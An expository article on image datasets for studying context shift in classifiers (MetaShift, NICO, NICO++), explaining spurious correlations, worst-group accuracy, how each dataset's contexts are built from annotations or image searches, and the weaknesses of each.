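# Natural context shift datasets: MetaShift, NICO and NICO++

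## Why classifiers are tested on photographs sorted by context

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers usually train a classifier on one part of a collection of labelled photographs and test it on the rest, so the training and test photographs look alike. The photographs it is later used on may look quite different. MetaShift, NICO and NICO++ are collections for studying that difference. Each sorts ordinary photographs by what surrounds or accompanies the object ("dog with surfboard", "cow on snow"), so that researchers can train a classifier on objects in some surroundings and test it on objects in others.

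A classifier might be trained on photographs that show cats indoors, on sofas and beds, and dogs outdoors, next to boats and surfboards. Two rules fit these photographs equally well. The classifier can recognize the animal, or it can recognize the setting and treat furniture as a sign of a cat and open air as a sign of a dog. The labels don't favor the first rule, because each one names the whole picture without marking where the animal is. The two rules disagree on a photograph of a dog on a shelf, which a classifier that learned the setting will label "cat".

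Liang and Zou (2022) ran this test in *MetaShift* with 129 photographs of dogs on shelves. An ordinary classifier trained on those cats and dogs got 24% of them right. Random guessing would get about half, so something in the photographs pushed the classifier towards "cat". The furniture is the obvious candidate, but the dogs' size may also have contributed, since a dog on a shelf is presumably small.

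Classifiers can use the room as a cue because backgrounds carry a lot of information about objects. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, removed the objects from photographs of nine broad classes and trained classifiers on the backgrounds alone. These classifiers picked the right class for roughly 40–50% of test images, compared with 11% for guessing. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested six classifiers, each choosing among a thousand classes, on backgrounds with the object removed. The classifiers named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, and about a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the true one.

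### The terms, applied to the cats and dogs

A *context* is anything in a photograph, other than the class of the object, that researchers use to group images of that class. Examples are a shelf, "indoors", "rainy", and attributes of the object itself, such as a dog's colour or what it is doing. Each group is called a *context subset* and is written with the context in brackets after the class, so dog(shelf) is the set of all dog photographs with a shelf in them. A photograph can belong to several context subsets. For example, a photograph of a dog on grass with a frisbee is in both dog(grass) and dog(frisbee).

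A *spurious correlation* is an association between context and class that holds in the training data but fails in the test data. The association between indoor settings and cats is spurious if the test data includes indoor dogs. If there were none, the association would be a useful clue, like those people use when an object is blurred or half hidden. So one can't tell from the training photographs alone whether a correlation is spurious.

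*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training. A loss function ℓ gives each training image a penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to make the average penalty over all n images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

In the hardest version of another of Liang and Zou's experiments, only 17 of the 1,700 training images (1%) show an outdoor cat or an indoor dog. A classifier that labelled every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog would therefore be 99% accurate on the training set. Learning what cats and dogs look like could raise its average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

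A *group* is all images with one combination of class and context. Two animals and two places make four groups: cat(indoor) and dog(outdoor), which are common in this training set, and cat(outdoor) and dog(indoor), which are rare. The classifier that predicts the animal from the place scores 0% on both rare groups, but its average accuracy would still be 99% on test data with the same proportions as the training data. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's accuracy on its lowest-scoring group.

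Test sets can differ from training sets in two ways that matter here. In *domain generalization*, the test contexts are absent from training, as in the shelf example, where no training photograph shows a dog on a shelf. In *subpopulation shift*, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. For example, outdoor cats and indoor dogs make up 1% of the 1,700 training images but half of the test set. Under subpopulation shift, a training method can give extra weight to the few indoor dogs it has, whereas in domain generalization it has no shelf dogs to give weight to. Which kind of shift a photograph tests partly depends on how finely the photographs are sorted. A picture of a dog on a shelf tests domain generalization if its context is labeled "shelf", but subpopulation shift if the label is "indoors" and the training set has a few indoor dogs.

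### Pasting, altering and sorting

Testing whether a classifier relies on the background requires images of objects in unusual settings, which can be made by editing photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and placing them on landscapes from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. A network trained by ERM fitted every group in the training set perfectly, including those 56 images, but its accuracy on new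 images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

Pasting lets a dataset's makers put the same bird on a lake or in a forest without changing the bird, and set the correlation between object and background to any strength they like. Bersch and colleagues combined 1,137 backgrounds, with the original object painted out, with objects from 918 classes. That allows about 14 million pairings, far more than anyone could find in real photographs. They ranked the pairings by how unrelated object and background are. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related pairings than on the most related, and it fell in all 35 models.

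But pasting an object onto a new background changes more than the context. The cut leaves edges, the object may be the wrong size for the scene, and it was lit somewhere else. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) classified 96.2% of unedited photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the object was pasted onto a background from another photograph of the same class, and to 76.3% when the background came from a random class. About 14 points of the 20-point drop therefore occur even when the background still fits the class. Some of those 14 may reflect the loss of useful detail in the original background, but clumsy cutting must account for a good part of them. Only the remaining 6 points measure the effect of a misleading background.

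Blanking out an object can also leave its size visible. When Xiao and colleagues did this, the hole still showed how big the object had been, and a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the resulting pictures. Bersch and colleagues likewise warn against treating the gap between their composites and the original photographs as an effect of context. They checked whether pasting causes the decline among the composites, and found that the decline remains in all 35 models after adjusting for placement, scale and visible seams. The artifacts therefore distort the size of the effect but do not fully account for it.

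A researcher can also leave the objects where they are and alter the pixels. The usual example is Colored MNIST, made from a well-known set of handwritten digits. In the version used in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), the digits come in two colours, and colour agrees with the label at a rate the experimenter fixes. Other datasets blur or rotate pictures. These methods give very tight control, because two versions of an image differ only in what the experimenter changed. But they can't show an object in a new setting, such as a dog on a shelf. Liang and Zou object that such transformations mostly don't resemble the shifts that occur in real photographs. In their conference slides, they go further and describe existing shift datasets as mostly synthetic. That is a little strong, since their own paper lists several collections of unedited pictures from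 different hospitals or wildlife cameras. They make a better point about those collections, which is that they lack systematic notes on what differs from one source to the next.

Sorting unedited photographs is the third way, and the three datasets do it on different scales.

MetaShift takes its photographs and contexts from Visual Genome, which lists the objects in each picture. MetaShift has 12,868 context subsets across 410 classes. Liang and Zou also supply a distance between any two subsets of a class, so users can choose a mild or severe shift. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) still uses MetaShift, alongside Waterbirds, to test a training method.

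In *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, He, Shen and Cui (2019) built the older dataset, NICO, by searching the web for an object together with a context. They kept nearly 25,000 images of 19 kinds of animal and vehicle, in 188 contexts. Some contexts are attributes of the object (white bear, climbing monkey) and others are backgrounds or scenes (cat on snow). He and colleagues wanted data that deliberately break the standard assumption that training and test images are "independent and identically distributed" (I.I.D.), meaning separate draws from one distribution. They also chose not to centre the objects or adjust the framing, so that the images would be closer to the photographs people really take.

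*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) is a larger successor to NICO, with 232,400 images in 80 categories. In NICO, the contexts differ from class to class, which makes it awkward to hold out one context for all classes at once. NICO++ has ten contexts that all 80 categories share, and another ten that are specific to each category.

Someone who sorts photographs controls which contexts go into training and how many images come from each, but very little else. The dogs in dog(surfboard) are different from those in dog(shelf), probably bigger, quite possibly wet, and further from the camera. If accuracy drops between the two subsets, the cause may be the surfboard, the breed, or the size of the dog in the frame. When the context is an attribute, the object itself can change. Most of NICO's white bears must be polar bears, so a test that moves from brown bears to white ones changes the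 species as well as the context. Pasting the same object onto different backgrounds avoids these problems but introduces seams that sorted photographs don't have. Neither method gives a photograph of the same dog, in the same pose and light, in another room.

### An earlier split by co-occurrence

The idea of using object annotations to find an object without its usual company predates MetaShift. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted skis in COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for every object. They found 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one. To find other pairs like this, they trained a classifier and computed, for a category b and a possible companion z,

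$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{mean predicted probability of } b \text{ where } b \text{ appears with } z}{\text{mean predicted probability of } b \text{ where } b \text{ appears without } z}$$

A high ratio means the classifier's confidence in "ski" falls when the person is missing. The researchers kept the 20 categories with the highest ratios, considering only companions that appear reasonably often. For each pair, they made a "co-occur" test set, where the object always appears with its companion, and an "exclusive" test set, where it never does. A standard classifier's mean average precision was 66.2 on the co-occur images and 24.5 on the exclusive ones. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well the classifier ranks images that contain the object above images that don't.

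The gap is real, but it probably overstates how much classifiers rely on context. Singh and colleagues picked these pairs because confidence dropped without the companion, so some gap was bound to appear. Average precision also tends to fall when there are few positive images to find, and exclusive images are rare by construction. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), an independent reproduction, reports similar gaps for attributes of animals. For "white", whose usual companion is "ground", the scores were 86.3 with it and 27.5 without, close to the original 85.8 and 24.8. One pair showed the opposite effect, with "spots" scoring slightly higher without "long legs", which suggests some caution about single pairs.

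Singh and colleagues found that dropping every training image in which object and companion appear together raised the exclusive score only from 24.5 to 28.4, while the co-occur score fell from 66.2 to 28.7. Part of that drop must come from having fewer images, but it is still a reason not to treat context as mere contamination. They also noticed that people photograph skateboards from much the same angle when someone is riding them and from many different angles when nobody is. Photographs sorted by whether a rider is present therefore also differ in viewpoint, which clearly illustrates the weakness of sorting by context.

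### Two meanings of "natural"

Liang and Zou describe MetaShift as sets of natural images, and they also write that "indoor/outdoor" has a natural spurious correlation with "cat" and "dog". "Natural" means unedited when it describes the images, but it means occurring in the world when it describes the correlation. The correlation in an experiment should be called natural only if it occurs in the world at about the strength the experiment uses.

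Waterbirds is natural in neither sense, since its makers edited the pictures and chose the 95%. The skis in COCO-Stuff come closer to both. Nobody edited the photographs, and nobody chose the share of skis that appear with a person, which is about 99%. That share describes skis in photographs, though, and people seldom photograph skis in storage. The cats and dogs are harder to place. Every picture is a real photograph, but Liang and Zou set the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs at 1%. The fact that the pictures are unedited doesn't show whether any ordinary collection of pet photographs is that lopsided.

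## Building contexts from scene annotations: MetaShift

Liang and Zou didn't label any photographs themselves, so the contexts in MetaShift depend on what Visual Genome's annotators chose to mention.

*Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) annotates about 108,000 photographs from the photo-sharing website Flickr. More than 33,000 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, described the photographs. The first worker drew three boxes on a photograph and wrote a phrase about each, such as "yellow fire hydrant". The next worker saw some of the earlier phrases and had to write new ones, and so on until the photograph had 50. Other workers read the phrases, drew a tight box around each object mentioned, and added attributes ("yellow") and relations ("jumping over"). The annotated objects, attributes and relations in an image make up its *scene graph*,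 which has 21 objects on average.

The workers could use any words they liked, and they named more than 17,000 kinds of object. In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) cleaned up the graphs to generate questions about the pictures automatically. They fixed typos, merged synonyms and dropped rare or vague terms, which left 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They also removed relations that sounded wrong, such as a hand hugging a bear.

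MetaShift uses this cleaned version, which covers 113,018 images and, by Liang and Zou's count, 1,702 object classes. They could probably sort slightly fewer than all of these images, because Hudson and Manning kept about 5,000 scene graphs hidden for their test set, and MetaShift's *Getting Started* page mentions only the training and validation graphs.

### What "cat with sink" means

MetaShift mainly uses the names of the objects in a scene graph and leaves out most of the relations between them. So cat(sink) is the set of cat photographs that also contain a sink. The cat may be in the sink, under it or on the other side of the room.

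For example, the *Dataset Card for MetaShift* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, has a sample entry that files a photograph under cat(ground). In the scene graph, however, the cat is "perched on" a dock and "to the left of" the ground. Someone who used this photograph to test a classifier on cats on the ground would be testing it on a cat on a dock.

MetaShift gives up some precision to get enough images. Using the relations would make the contexts more exact, but the subsets would be much smaller. For example, there may be plenty of photographs with a cat and a sink, but far fewer with a cat in a sink.

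A photograph of a dog in a truck can be in two MetaShift subsets, dog(truck) and truck(dog). The correct answer is "dog" in the first, where the truck is context, and "truck" in the second, where the dog is context, so the photograph alone doesn't determine which object is the subject.

### From tags to a meta-graph

Liang and Zou build the contexts separately for each class. For cats, they collect every photograph whose scene graph includes a cat. They then make one candidate subset for every tag, such as all the cats with a sink or all the cats with a fence. They drop any subset below a minimum size, such as 25 images.

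The file Liang and Zou released lists 17,938 subsets, of which 13,543 have more than 25 valid images, so this threshold removes about a quarter of them. That quarter probably includes some of the most useful tests. Photos of dogs on ironing boards, for example, would be a good test of whether a classifier recognizes dogs, but few exist. The Hugging Face version also requires each class to have at least five subsets. This second rule may explain why Liang and Zou report 12,868 subsets in the paper, 675 fewer than the released file has above the size threshold. Users of the Hugging Face version can lower both limits.

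Many of the remaining subsets share photographs. Most cats near a faucet are also near a sink, so cat(faucet) and cat(sink) largely describe the same situation. To measure this, Liang and Zou compute the *overlap coefficient* of each pair of subsets X and Y:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

The overlap coefficient divides the number of photographs in both subsets by the size of the smaller subset. Suppose 60 cat photographs have a sink, 40 have a faucet, and 30 have both. The overlap coefficient is 30/40 = 0.75. The Jaccard index, a more familiar measure, divides instead by the number of photographs in at least one of the subsets. That number is 60 + 40 − 30 = 70, so the index is 30/70, or about 0.43.

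The two measures differ most when one context is rare. Suppose 400 dog photographs have grass and 25 have a frisbee, and all 25 frisbee photographs also have grass. The overlap coefficient divides the 25 shared photographs by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1. The Jaccard index divides them by the size of the union, which gives 25/400, or about 0.06, and would make the two contexts look almost unrelated. The overlap coefficient is therefore the better choice for finding out whether one context is a special case of another.

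But it also makes common contexts look related to everything. Suppose grass appears in 400 of 1,000 dog photographs, and some other context has 25 photographs and no connection with grass at all. By chance alone, about 40% of those 25 will have grass in them, so the overlap coefficient will be about 0.4. In general, if a class has N photographs and two contexts are unrelated, their expected overlap is

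$$\frac{|X|\,|Y|/N}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}=\frac{\max(|X|,|Y|)}{N}$$

which is just the share of the class's photographs that contain the more common context. A high overlap with grass therefore says little until one knows how common grass is. In the sink example, if there were 600 cat photographs altogether, chance would give an overlap of 60/600 = 0.1. The actual 0.75 is far above that, so the connection between sinks and faucets is real.

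Liang and Zou then draw a graph for each class, the *meta-graph*. Each node is a context subset, and each edge is weighted by the overlap coefficient of the two subsets it connects. They remove edges with weights below a cutoff, giving 0.1 as an example. At that cutoff, a subset of 25 images needs to share only three with a larger one to keep the edge between them, and any context that appears in well over a tenth of a class's images will probably keep its edges to most of the smaller contexts. They also use the graph to compute the spectral distance between contexts.

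The last step is to find groups of similar contexts, such as the various things one finds in a bathroom. Liang and Zou use the *Louvain algorithm*, a standard method for finding communities in a network, meaning groups of nodes with many connections among themselves and few to the rest. It scores a grouping by its *modularity*:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

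Here A_ij is the weight of the edge between contexts i and j, k_i is the total weight of the edges at i, and m is the total weight of the edges in the graph. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same community and 0 if they aren't. The term in brackets is the difference between an edge's actual weight and the weight expected if edges were placed at random. Modularity is therefore high when the contexts within each community overlap more than expected by chance.

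The algorithm starts with each context in its own community. It moves contexts one at a time into whichever neighbouring community raises modularity most, until no single move raises it. It then shrinks each community to a single node, keeps the weights between communities, and repeats the process on the smaller graph. For example, sink and faucet might join in the first round, and their community might merge with one containing toilet and towel in the second. The algorithm ends when neither moving nor merging raises modularity.

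This partly offsets the problem with common contexts. Grass has edges to almost everything, so its k is large, and the expected edge weight in the formula between grass and any other context is high. But the search is greedy. It takes whatever improvement is available at each step, so it can miss the best grouping. It also doesn't name the communities, so a person has to look at each one and decide whether a label like "bathroom" fits.

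Liang and Zou used these communities to merge similar subsets before testing classifiers. Otherwise they might have trained a classifier on cats with sinks and tested it on cats with faucets, which are nearly the same context.

### The size of the result, and a second version

MetaShift's 12,868 context subsets come to 31.4 per class, with 200.4 images in the average subset. There are 1,853 distinct contexts:

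| Kind of context | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Other objects | 1,702 | sink, frisbee, truck |
| General settings | 37 | indoors, rainy, beach, kitchen |
| Attributes of the object | 114 | white, wooden, sitting, young |

These averages imply about 2.6 million subset memberships for at most 113,018 photographs, so each photograph appears in roughly 23 subsets on average. MetaShift's 12,868 subsets are therefore overlapping selections from one medium-sized collection rather than independent datasets. Before running an experiment, researchers have to remove photographs that appear in both the training and the test subsets.

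The photographs also reflect what people post on Flickr. The most common subject in Visual Genome is skiing, with 2,612 images, and Krishna and colleagues say that surfboarding is over-represented too. That may be why there are enough images of dogs with surfboards to make a subset.

Liang and Zou repeated the construction on COCO, another large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They got 1,321 subsets and 80 meta-graphs, one for each class. The subsets average 389 images but the median is only 124, so a few very large subsets pull up the average. The same may be true of the Visual Genome version, for which they report no median.

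They also rebuilt their test of indoor and outdoor cats and dogs using COCO photographs. They counted a photograph as indoors if it contained objects such as furniture, kitchenware or appliances, and as outdoors if it contained objects such as vehicles or sports equipment. With 3,000 training images, ERM's accuracy on the worst group fell from 72.2% when outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up 13% of the training set to 45.2% when they made up 1%. In the Visual Genome version it also fell, from 71.5% at 12% to 56.2% at 1%.

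This is decent evidence that the procedure works on other labels, but weaker evidence that it works on other photographs, since Visual Genome's original photographs all come from COCO and the two versions probably share some of them. The COCO version also shows that the procedure needs a wide range of labels. COCO's annotators worked from a fixed list of object types, which gives about 17 contexts per class, roughly half as many as in MetaShift, and none for shelves or grass. The rule for indoors is also crude, since it would count a dog at a picnic with cups on the blanket as indoors.

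### What a missing tag means

A sink tag on a photograph is good evidence that the photograph contains a sink. Krishna and colleagues had three workers vote on most annotations and kept those with at least two votes. They used a faster check for the objects. These checks only catch mistakes in what someone wrote, so they would miss a sink that nobody mentioned.

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, argue that this is true of object labels in general. An object that an annotator has marked is very likely there, but a missing label is only weak evidence that the object is absent. One of their examples is a Visual Genome picture with unlabelled people, clothing and a tree. Hudson and Manning also say that Visual Genome can't guarantee full coverage. To confirm that an object was absent, they ran object detectors (programs that find and name objects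 in a picture).

There seems to be no published measurement of how many objects Visual Genome leaves out. The closest figures come from other collections. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), two experts looked for unlabelled objects in 100 random images and found that the labels covered only 43% of the object types present, out of 600 possible types. However, those labels started as a classifier's guesses, which people then checked. Visual Genome was annotated quite differently, by asking people to write 50 phrases about each picture. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that a careful re-annotation of COCO increased the number of labelled objects by 40%, largely because many had been missing. That figure overstates the problem for contexts, because if a photograph already has one labelled person, finding nine more in the background doesn't change whether it belongs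 in dog(person).

Annotators must have left out the colour of more than half the objects in Visual Genome, though. Nearly every visible object has a colour, but by Krishna and colleagues' numbers, only about 45% of the objects have any attribute. In the sample from Hugging Face, the graph lists the cat as "small" and gives no colour, so that cat can't appear in cat(black), cat(white) or cat(orange), whatever colour it is.

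The omissions probably aren't random, so they may bias the subsets as well as shrink them. Krishna and colleagues noticed that people describe the most prominent part of a picture first. They will almost certainly mention a sink that fills half the photograph but may leave out one in the corner, so cat(sink) probably has more conspicuous sinks than a random sample of cats near sinks would. To get more variety, the software also rejected phrases that were too similar to the 100 most common ones, such as "sky is blue". Sky and grass are still among the most common things in the descriptions, but how often they appear partly reflects this rule.

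Missing tags also distort the meta-graph. In the earlier example of 60 cats with sinks and 40 with faucets, if annotators mention 80% of the sinks and, independently, 80% of the faucets, the subsets shrink to 48 and 32. A photograph counts as shared only if annotators mentioned both objects, so the number of shared photographs falls from 30 to 30 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 19. The overlap falls from 0.75 to 0.6. If annotators mentioned only 43% of each object, it would fall to about 0.32. When mentions are independent, the measured overlap is proportional to how often annotators mention the more common context.

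Real omissions may do less damage than this, because someone who writes "faucet above the sink" mentions both objects. But a weak edge in the meta-graph can mean either that two things rarely occur together or that people rarely mention both.

### Tags that describe the object, and tags inferred from other tags

Some of MetaShift's contexts are properties of the object itself. MetaShift's *Preview* page lists all 114 attributes ("leather" appears twice). They include colours, materials, poses, and pairs such as young and old, large and small, and male and female. Training a classifier on old dogs and testing it on young ones changes the animal itself, as with NICO's brown and white bears, so a low score doesn't show that the classifier relied on the background.

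Attributes also depend on the annotator's judgement. "Happy" is on the list, and people may disagree about whether a dog is happy. Liang and Zou warn that annotators may label people as male by default when the picture doesn't show their gender.

Even a tag for another object may not describe the surroundings. The scene graph of the cat on the dock lists "head" and "tail" as separate objects, so making a candidate subset for every tag would produce cat(head) and cat(tail). Since almost every cat has a head, cat(head) would contain the cats whose heads an annotator mentioned, which might be close-ups. A dataset builder has to remove such tags by hand, or at least avoid using them.

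MetaShift's general settings, such as "indoors", appear to come from the location and weather entries in the scene graphs. Hudson and Manning added these entries only when they could infer them directly from the objects listed. If MetaShift does use them, "indoors" often means that someone listed a bed, a sofa or something similar, and a photograph of a cat against a bare wall may have no setting at all. The cats labelled "indoors" would then be in more typical indoor scenes than indoor cats usually are. The cat on the dock has neither entry, although the trailer, the building and the dock suggest that it's outdoors.

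### Whether noise makes the test more realistic

Liang and Zou say that the noise from imperfect tags can make the tasks more challenging and more realistic. For example, a collection of dog photographs could plausibly be 80% indoors and 20% outdoors, but would rarely be 100% indoors.

Real collections are mixed, but a researcher with accurate tags can deliberately make an 80/20 mixture. If the tags are noisy, the researcher won't know the mixture's actual proportions.

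Noise can also make a test easier. In the hardest version of the cat and dog experiment, 17 of the 1,700 training images show an outdoor cat or an indoor dog. If the setting is wrong for just 1% of the other 1,683 images, perhaps because an annotator mentioned the trees outside a window, the classifier has about 17 more counterexamples like these to learn from, which doubles their true share to 2%. Errors in the test set have a similar effect. A classifier that relies entirely on the setting should get every indoor dog wrong, but if 10% of the "indoor" dogs are really outdoors, it will get those right.

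The reply also conflicts with the paper's claim that the meta-graph shows exactly what differs between the training and test data. If some dogs in the training set are next to shelves that nobody annotated, then dog(shelf) isn't a new context at test time. The subset names would still describe the difference roughly, but not exactly.

Annotation errors matter more for claims about a particular context or the size of a shift than for comparisons of two training methods on the same photographs, where both methods are exposed to the same errors. A broad contrast such as indoors and outdoors will probably remain clear despite a fair amount of noise.

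Detectors like those Hudson and Manning used could reduce the problem. A builder could run one over the dog pictures intended for training and remove any in which it finds a possible shelf, even with low confidence. But Hudson and Manning trained their detectors on Visual Genome itself. As Yang and colleagues point out, ordinary training treats every unlabelled region as background, so a detector trained on pictures with unlabelled shelves learns to overlook some shelves. For small experiments, checking by hand may be better. The test on dogs and shelves has 400 training images and 129 test images, which one person could check in an afternoon.

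## Building contexts by image search and hand checking: NICO and NICO++

Unlike MetaShift, NICO chose its contexts first, then searched the web for photographs of each one and discarded those that didn't fit.

### From Flickr tags to search phrases

He et al. picked NICO's classes from 272 candidates for COCO. They wanted the animals to look very different from each other, and the vehicles too. They chose ten animals (bear, bird, cat, cow, dog, elephant, horse, monkey, rat and sheep) and nine vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, helicopter, motorcycle, train and truck). These differences make errors easier to interpret. If a classifier labels a cow on snow as a bird, the similarity between cows and birds can explain little of the error.

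The contexts came from YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos with their owners' tags. For each class, He and colleagues listed the tags that often appear with it and dropped those that appear with only a few classes. From the rest, they selected by hand those that name an attribute of the object, a background or a scene.

They preferred shared tags because these allow harder tests. For example, cats and dogs both have the context "on snow", so a researcher can put cats on snow in the training set and keep dogs on snow for the test. A model that relies on snow to recognize cats is then likely to mislabel the dogs. This wouldn't work with a context that only dogs have.

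The filter can't have been strict, though. The 188 contexts in NICO use about 65 different phrases, and more than half of these phrases occur with only one class. Only elephants are "in zoo" or "in circus", and only rats are "in hole". A model trained on these contexts could therefore identify an elephant from the zoo alone.

He and colleagues then combined each class and context into a search phrase, such as "dog on snow", and entered it into Google and Bing image search. They took the top-ranked results as candidates and kept those that correctly showed both the class and the context. They aimed for enough images in every context and similar numbers across the contexts of a class.

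The 188 contexts are pairs of class and context. Seventeen classes have ten contexts each, while buses and trains have nine. The classes total 24,214 images, or about 129 per context, but contexts vary in size. There are 221 images of double-decker buses and only 35 of buses beside a traffic light. Eight of the animal contexts, including cats in water and rats on snow, have exactly 50 images, so 50 was probably a target that the collectors had trouble reaching.

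### Places, actions and properties of the animal

The lists for bears and dogs, with the number of images in each context, show how varied the contexts are:

| Kind of context | Bear | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Places | in forest (243), in water (169), on snow (111), on ground (97), on tree (70) | on beach (280), on snow (238), on grass (158), in water (139), in cage (122), at home (92), in street (87) |
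| Actions | lying (217), eating grass (133) | eating (264), lying (143), running (101) |
| Properties of the animal | black (245), brown (220), white (104) | none |

A photograph of a brown bear lying in a forest fits three of the bear contexts. MetaShift would put it in all three subsets if the annotators had recorded all three details. NICO divides the photographs of a class among its contexts, so this one would normally go under the context whose search phrase returned it. A photograph returned by two searches could end up in two contexts, since He and colleagues describe no check for duplicates.

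This matters for experiments on new contexts. Suppose a researcher holds out bear(in forest) for testing and trains on the other nine contexts. Some of the bears in bear(brown) and bear(lying) are probably in forests too, so the training set includes the test context under other names. The researcher would have to look through the training photographs to rule this out. He and colleagues list "orthogonal contexts" among their planned improvements, presumably meaning contexts that vary independently.

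Because of this mixture, shifts between contexts can also differ in kind. If a classifier is trained on dogs on grass and tested on dogs on snow, the background changes. The dogs may differ too, since there are probably more huskies in the snow, but the contexts don't require this. The change of background alone would not reduce the accuracy of a classifier that ignored the background.

In a shift from bear(white) to bear(on snow), the contexts can overlap, because one describes the animal and the other describes where it is. A polar bear on the ice fits both. A classifier trained on NICO's white bears has therefore probably seen a lot of snow and ice already, and what's new in the test is the brown and black fur. A classifier that had learned only to associate snow with bears could do well on this test, as long as the other animals in it weren't on snow too, while one that had learned to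 recognize white fur and ignore the snow could fail. The test would then favor the shortcut that NICO was meant to expose.

Action contexts can change both the object's appearance and its background. A lying dog has a different outline from a running one, and dogs seldom run indoors, so a low score on a shift from dog(lying) to dog(running) wouldn't show whether the pose or the background caused the errors.

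### A split by colour instead

Because of this mixture, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) did not use NICO's contexts in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They were studying prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing patches of it with learned examples of object parts. They wanted the training and test images to have different backgrounds, to see whether such networks learn to focus on the animal without explicit guidance. They judged that few of NICO's contexts represent distinct environments, so they split the animal photographs by colour instead, using the HSV system, which describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness.

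Their complaint is partly fair. Roughly 64 of the 100 animal contexts name some kind of place, so places aren't scarce, but they often overlap. Cats have both "in river" and "in water", and birds have both "on grass" and "on ground". The remaining contexts are mostly actions, which can happen almost anywhere.

A split by colour has a similar weakness, because the colour of a photograph includes the colour of the animal. It may separate snow from forest, but also white bears from black ones. The details of the rule are in the accompanying code rather than the paper, so a reader of the paper can't tell how much the animals' own colours affected the split.

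The networks classified 89.9% to 91.4% of the test images correctly. Schlinge and colleagues give no score for a random split of NICO, so it isn't clear whether the change of colours lowered the networks' accuracy. All of them started from a network trained on ImageNet, a very large labelled collection that includes many animals, which may have helped them classify images with new backgrounds.

A researcher who needs different backgrounds could instead keep only the place contexts and merge those that overlap. This would remove about a third of the animal contexts, but the remaining shifts would have names readers can understand. The researcher would still have to check for unlabeled forests and snow.

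Schlinge and colleagues count 12,980 animal images in NICO, but the class totals in the original paper by He and colleagues add up to 12,811. He and colleagues said they would keep expanding NICO, which may explain the difference. Results reported on "NICO" in different papers may therefore not be based on the same photographs.

### Ten contexts that every class shares

The 80 classes of NICO++ are 40 animals, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 other objects, such as chairs, hats and umbrellas. The ten contexts they share, which Zhang and colleagues call "common domains", are water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each class also has ten contexts of its own, which makes 1,600 pairs of class and context.

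In NICO, the most widespread context, "on snow", covers only 16 of the 19 classes, since birds, airplanes and boats lack it. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider NICO unsuitable for standard experiments in domain generalization. NICO++ has ten contexts shared by all 80 classes, so a researcher can train on images of every class on grass, on rock and in water, then test on images of every class on sand. Other older datasets also have contexts shared by all classes, but usually only four to six, so researchers tend to train on all but one and test on the last. With the ten in NICO++, they can test on several.

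Alignment also removes perfect clues like the elephant's zoo, since every common context occurs with every class. Weaker clues remain because each class's images are spread differently across the contexts. About 40% of the computer monitor images in the common contexts are under "indoor", compared with 8% of the dolphin images. A classifier trained on all these images could still learn that an indoor setting makes "monitor" more likely than "dolphin".

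### A million downloads and two annotators

Most of the photographs came from searches that combined a class with a phrase for the context, such as "dog sitting on grass". Zhang and colleagues used more than 32,000 such combinations, or about 20 for each pair of class and context. They downloaded over a million images, many of which didn't fit, and had two annotators check each one, keeping only those that both approved. That left 232,400 images, less than a quarter of the downloads.

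Requiring two annotators to agree can remove many errors. If 770,000 of the downloads don't fit and each annotator wrongly accepts 5% of them, a single annotator would let 38,500 bad images through. Only 1,925 would get past two annotators who made their mistakes independently. But the rule also discards good images, almost 10% of them if each annotator independently rejects 5%.

In practice, two people probably have trouble with the same pictures, such as one of a distant animal half hidden by reeds. Some errors will therefore remain, and the good images that the rule rejects will tend to be the unclear ones. As a result, NICO++ is probably easier to classify than the photographs people take.

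Photographs of some objects in some contexts are scarce, and agreement between annotators can't make up for that. Zhang and colleagues say that most common contexts hold at least 200 images and most class-specific ones at least 50. Only slightly more than half of the 800 pairs of a class and a common context have 200 or more. About a hundred others, including sharks in autumn, hot air balloons indoors and computer monitors in water, have exactly 50, and none has fewer. Many of the class-specific contexts have exactly 30. The collectors evidently had minimum numbers to reach, and the photographs they found for such odd combinations may be unusual in other ways.

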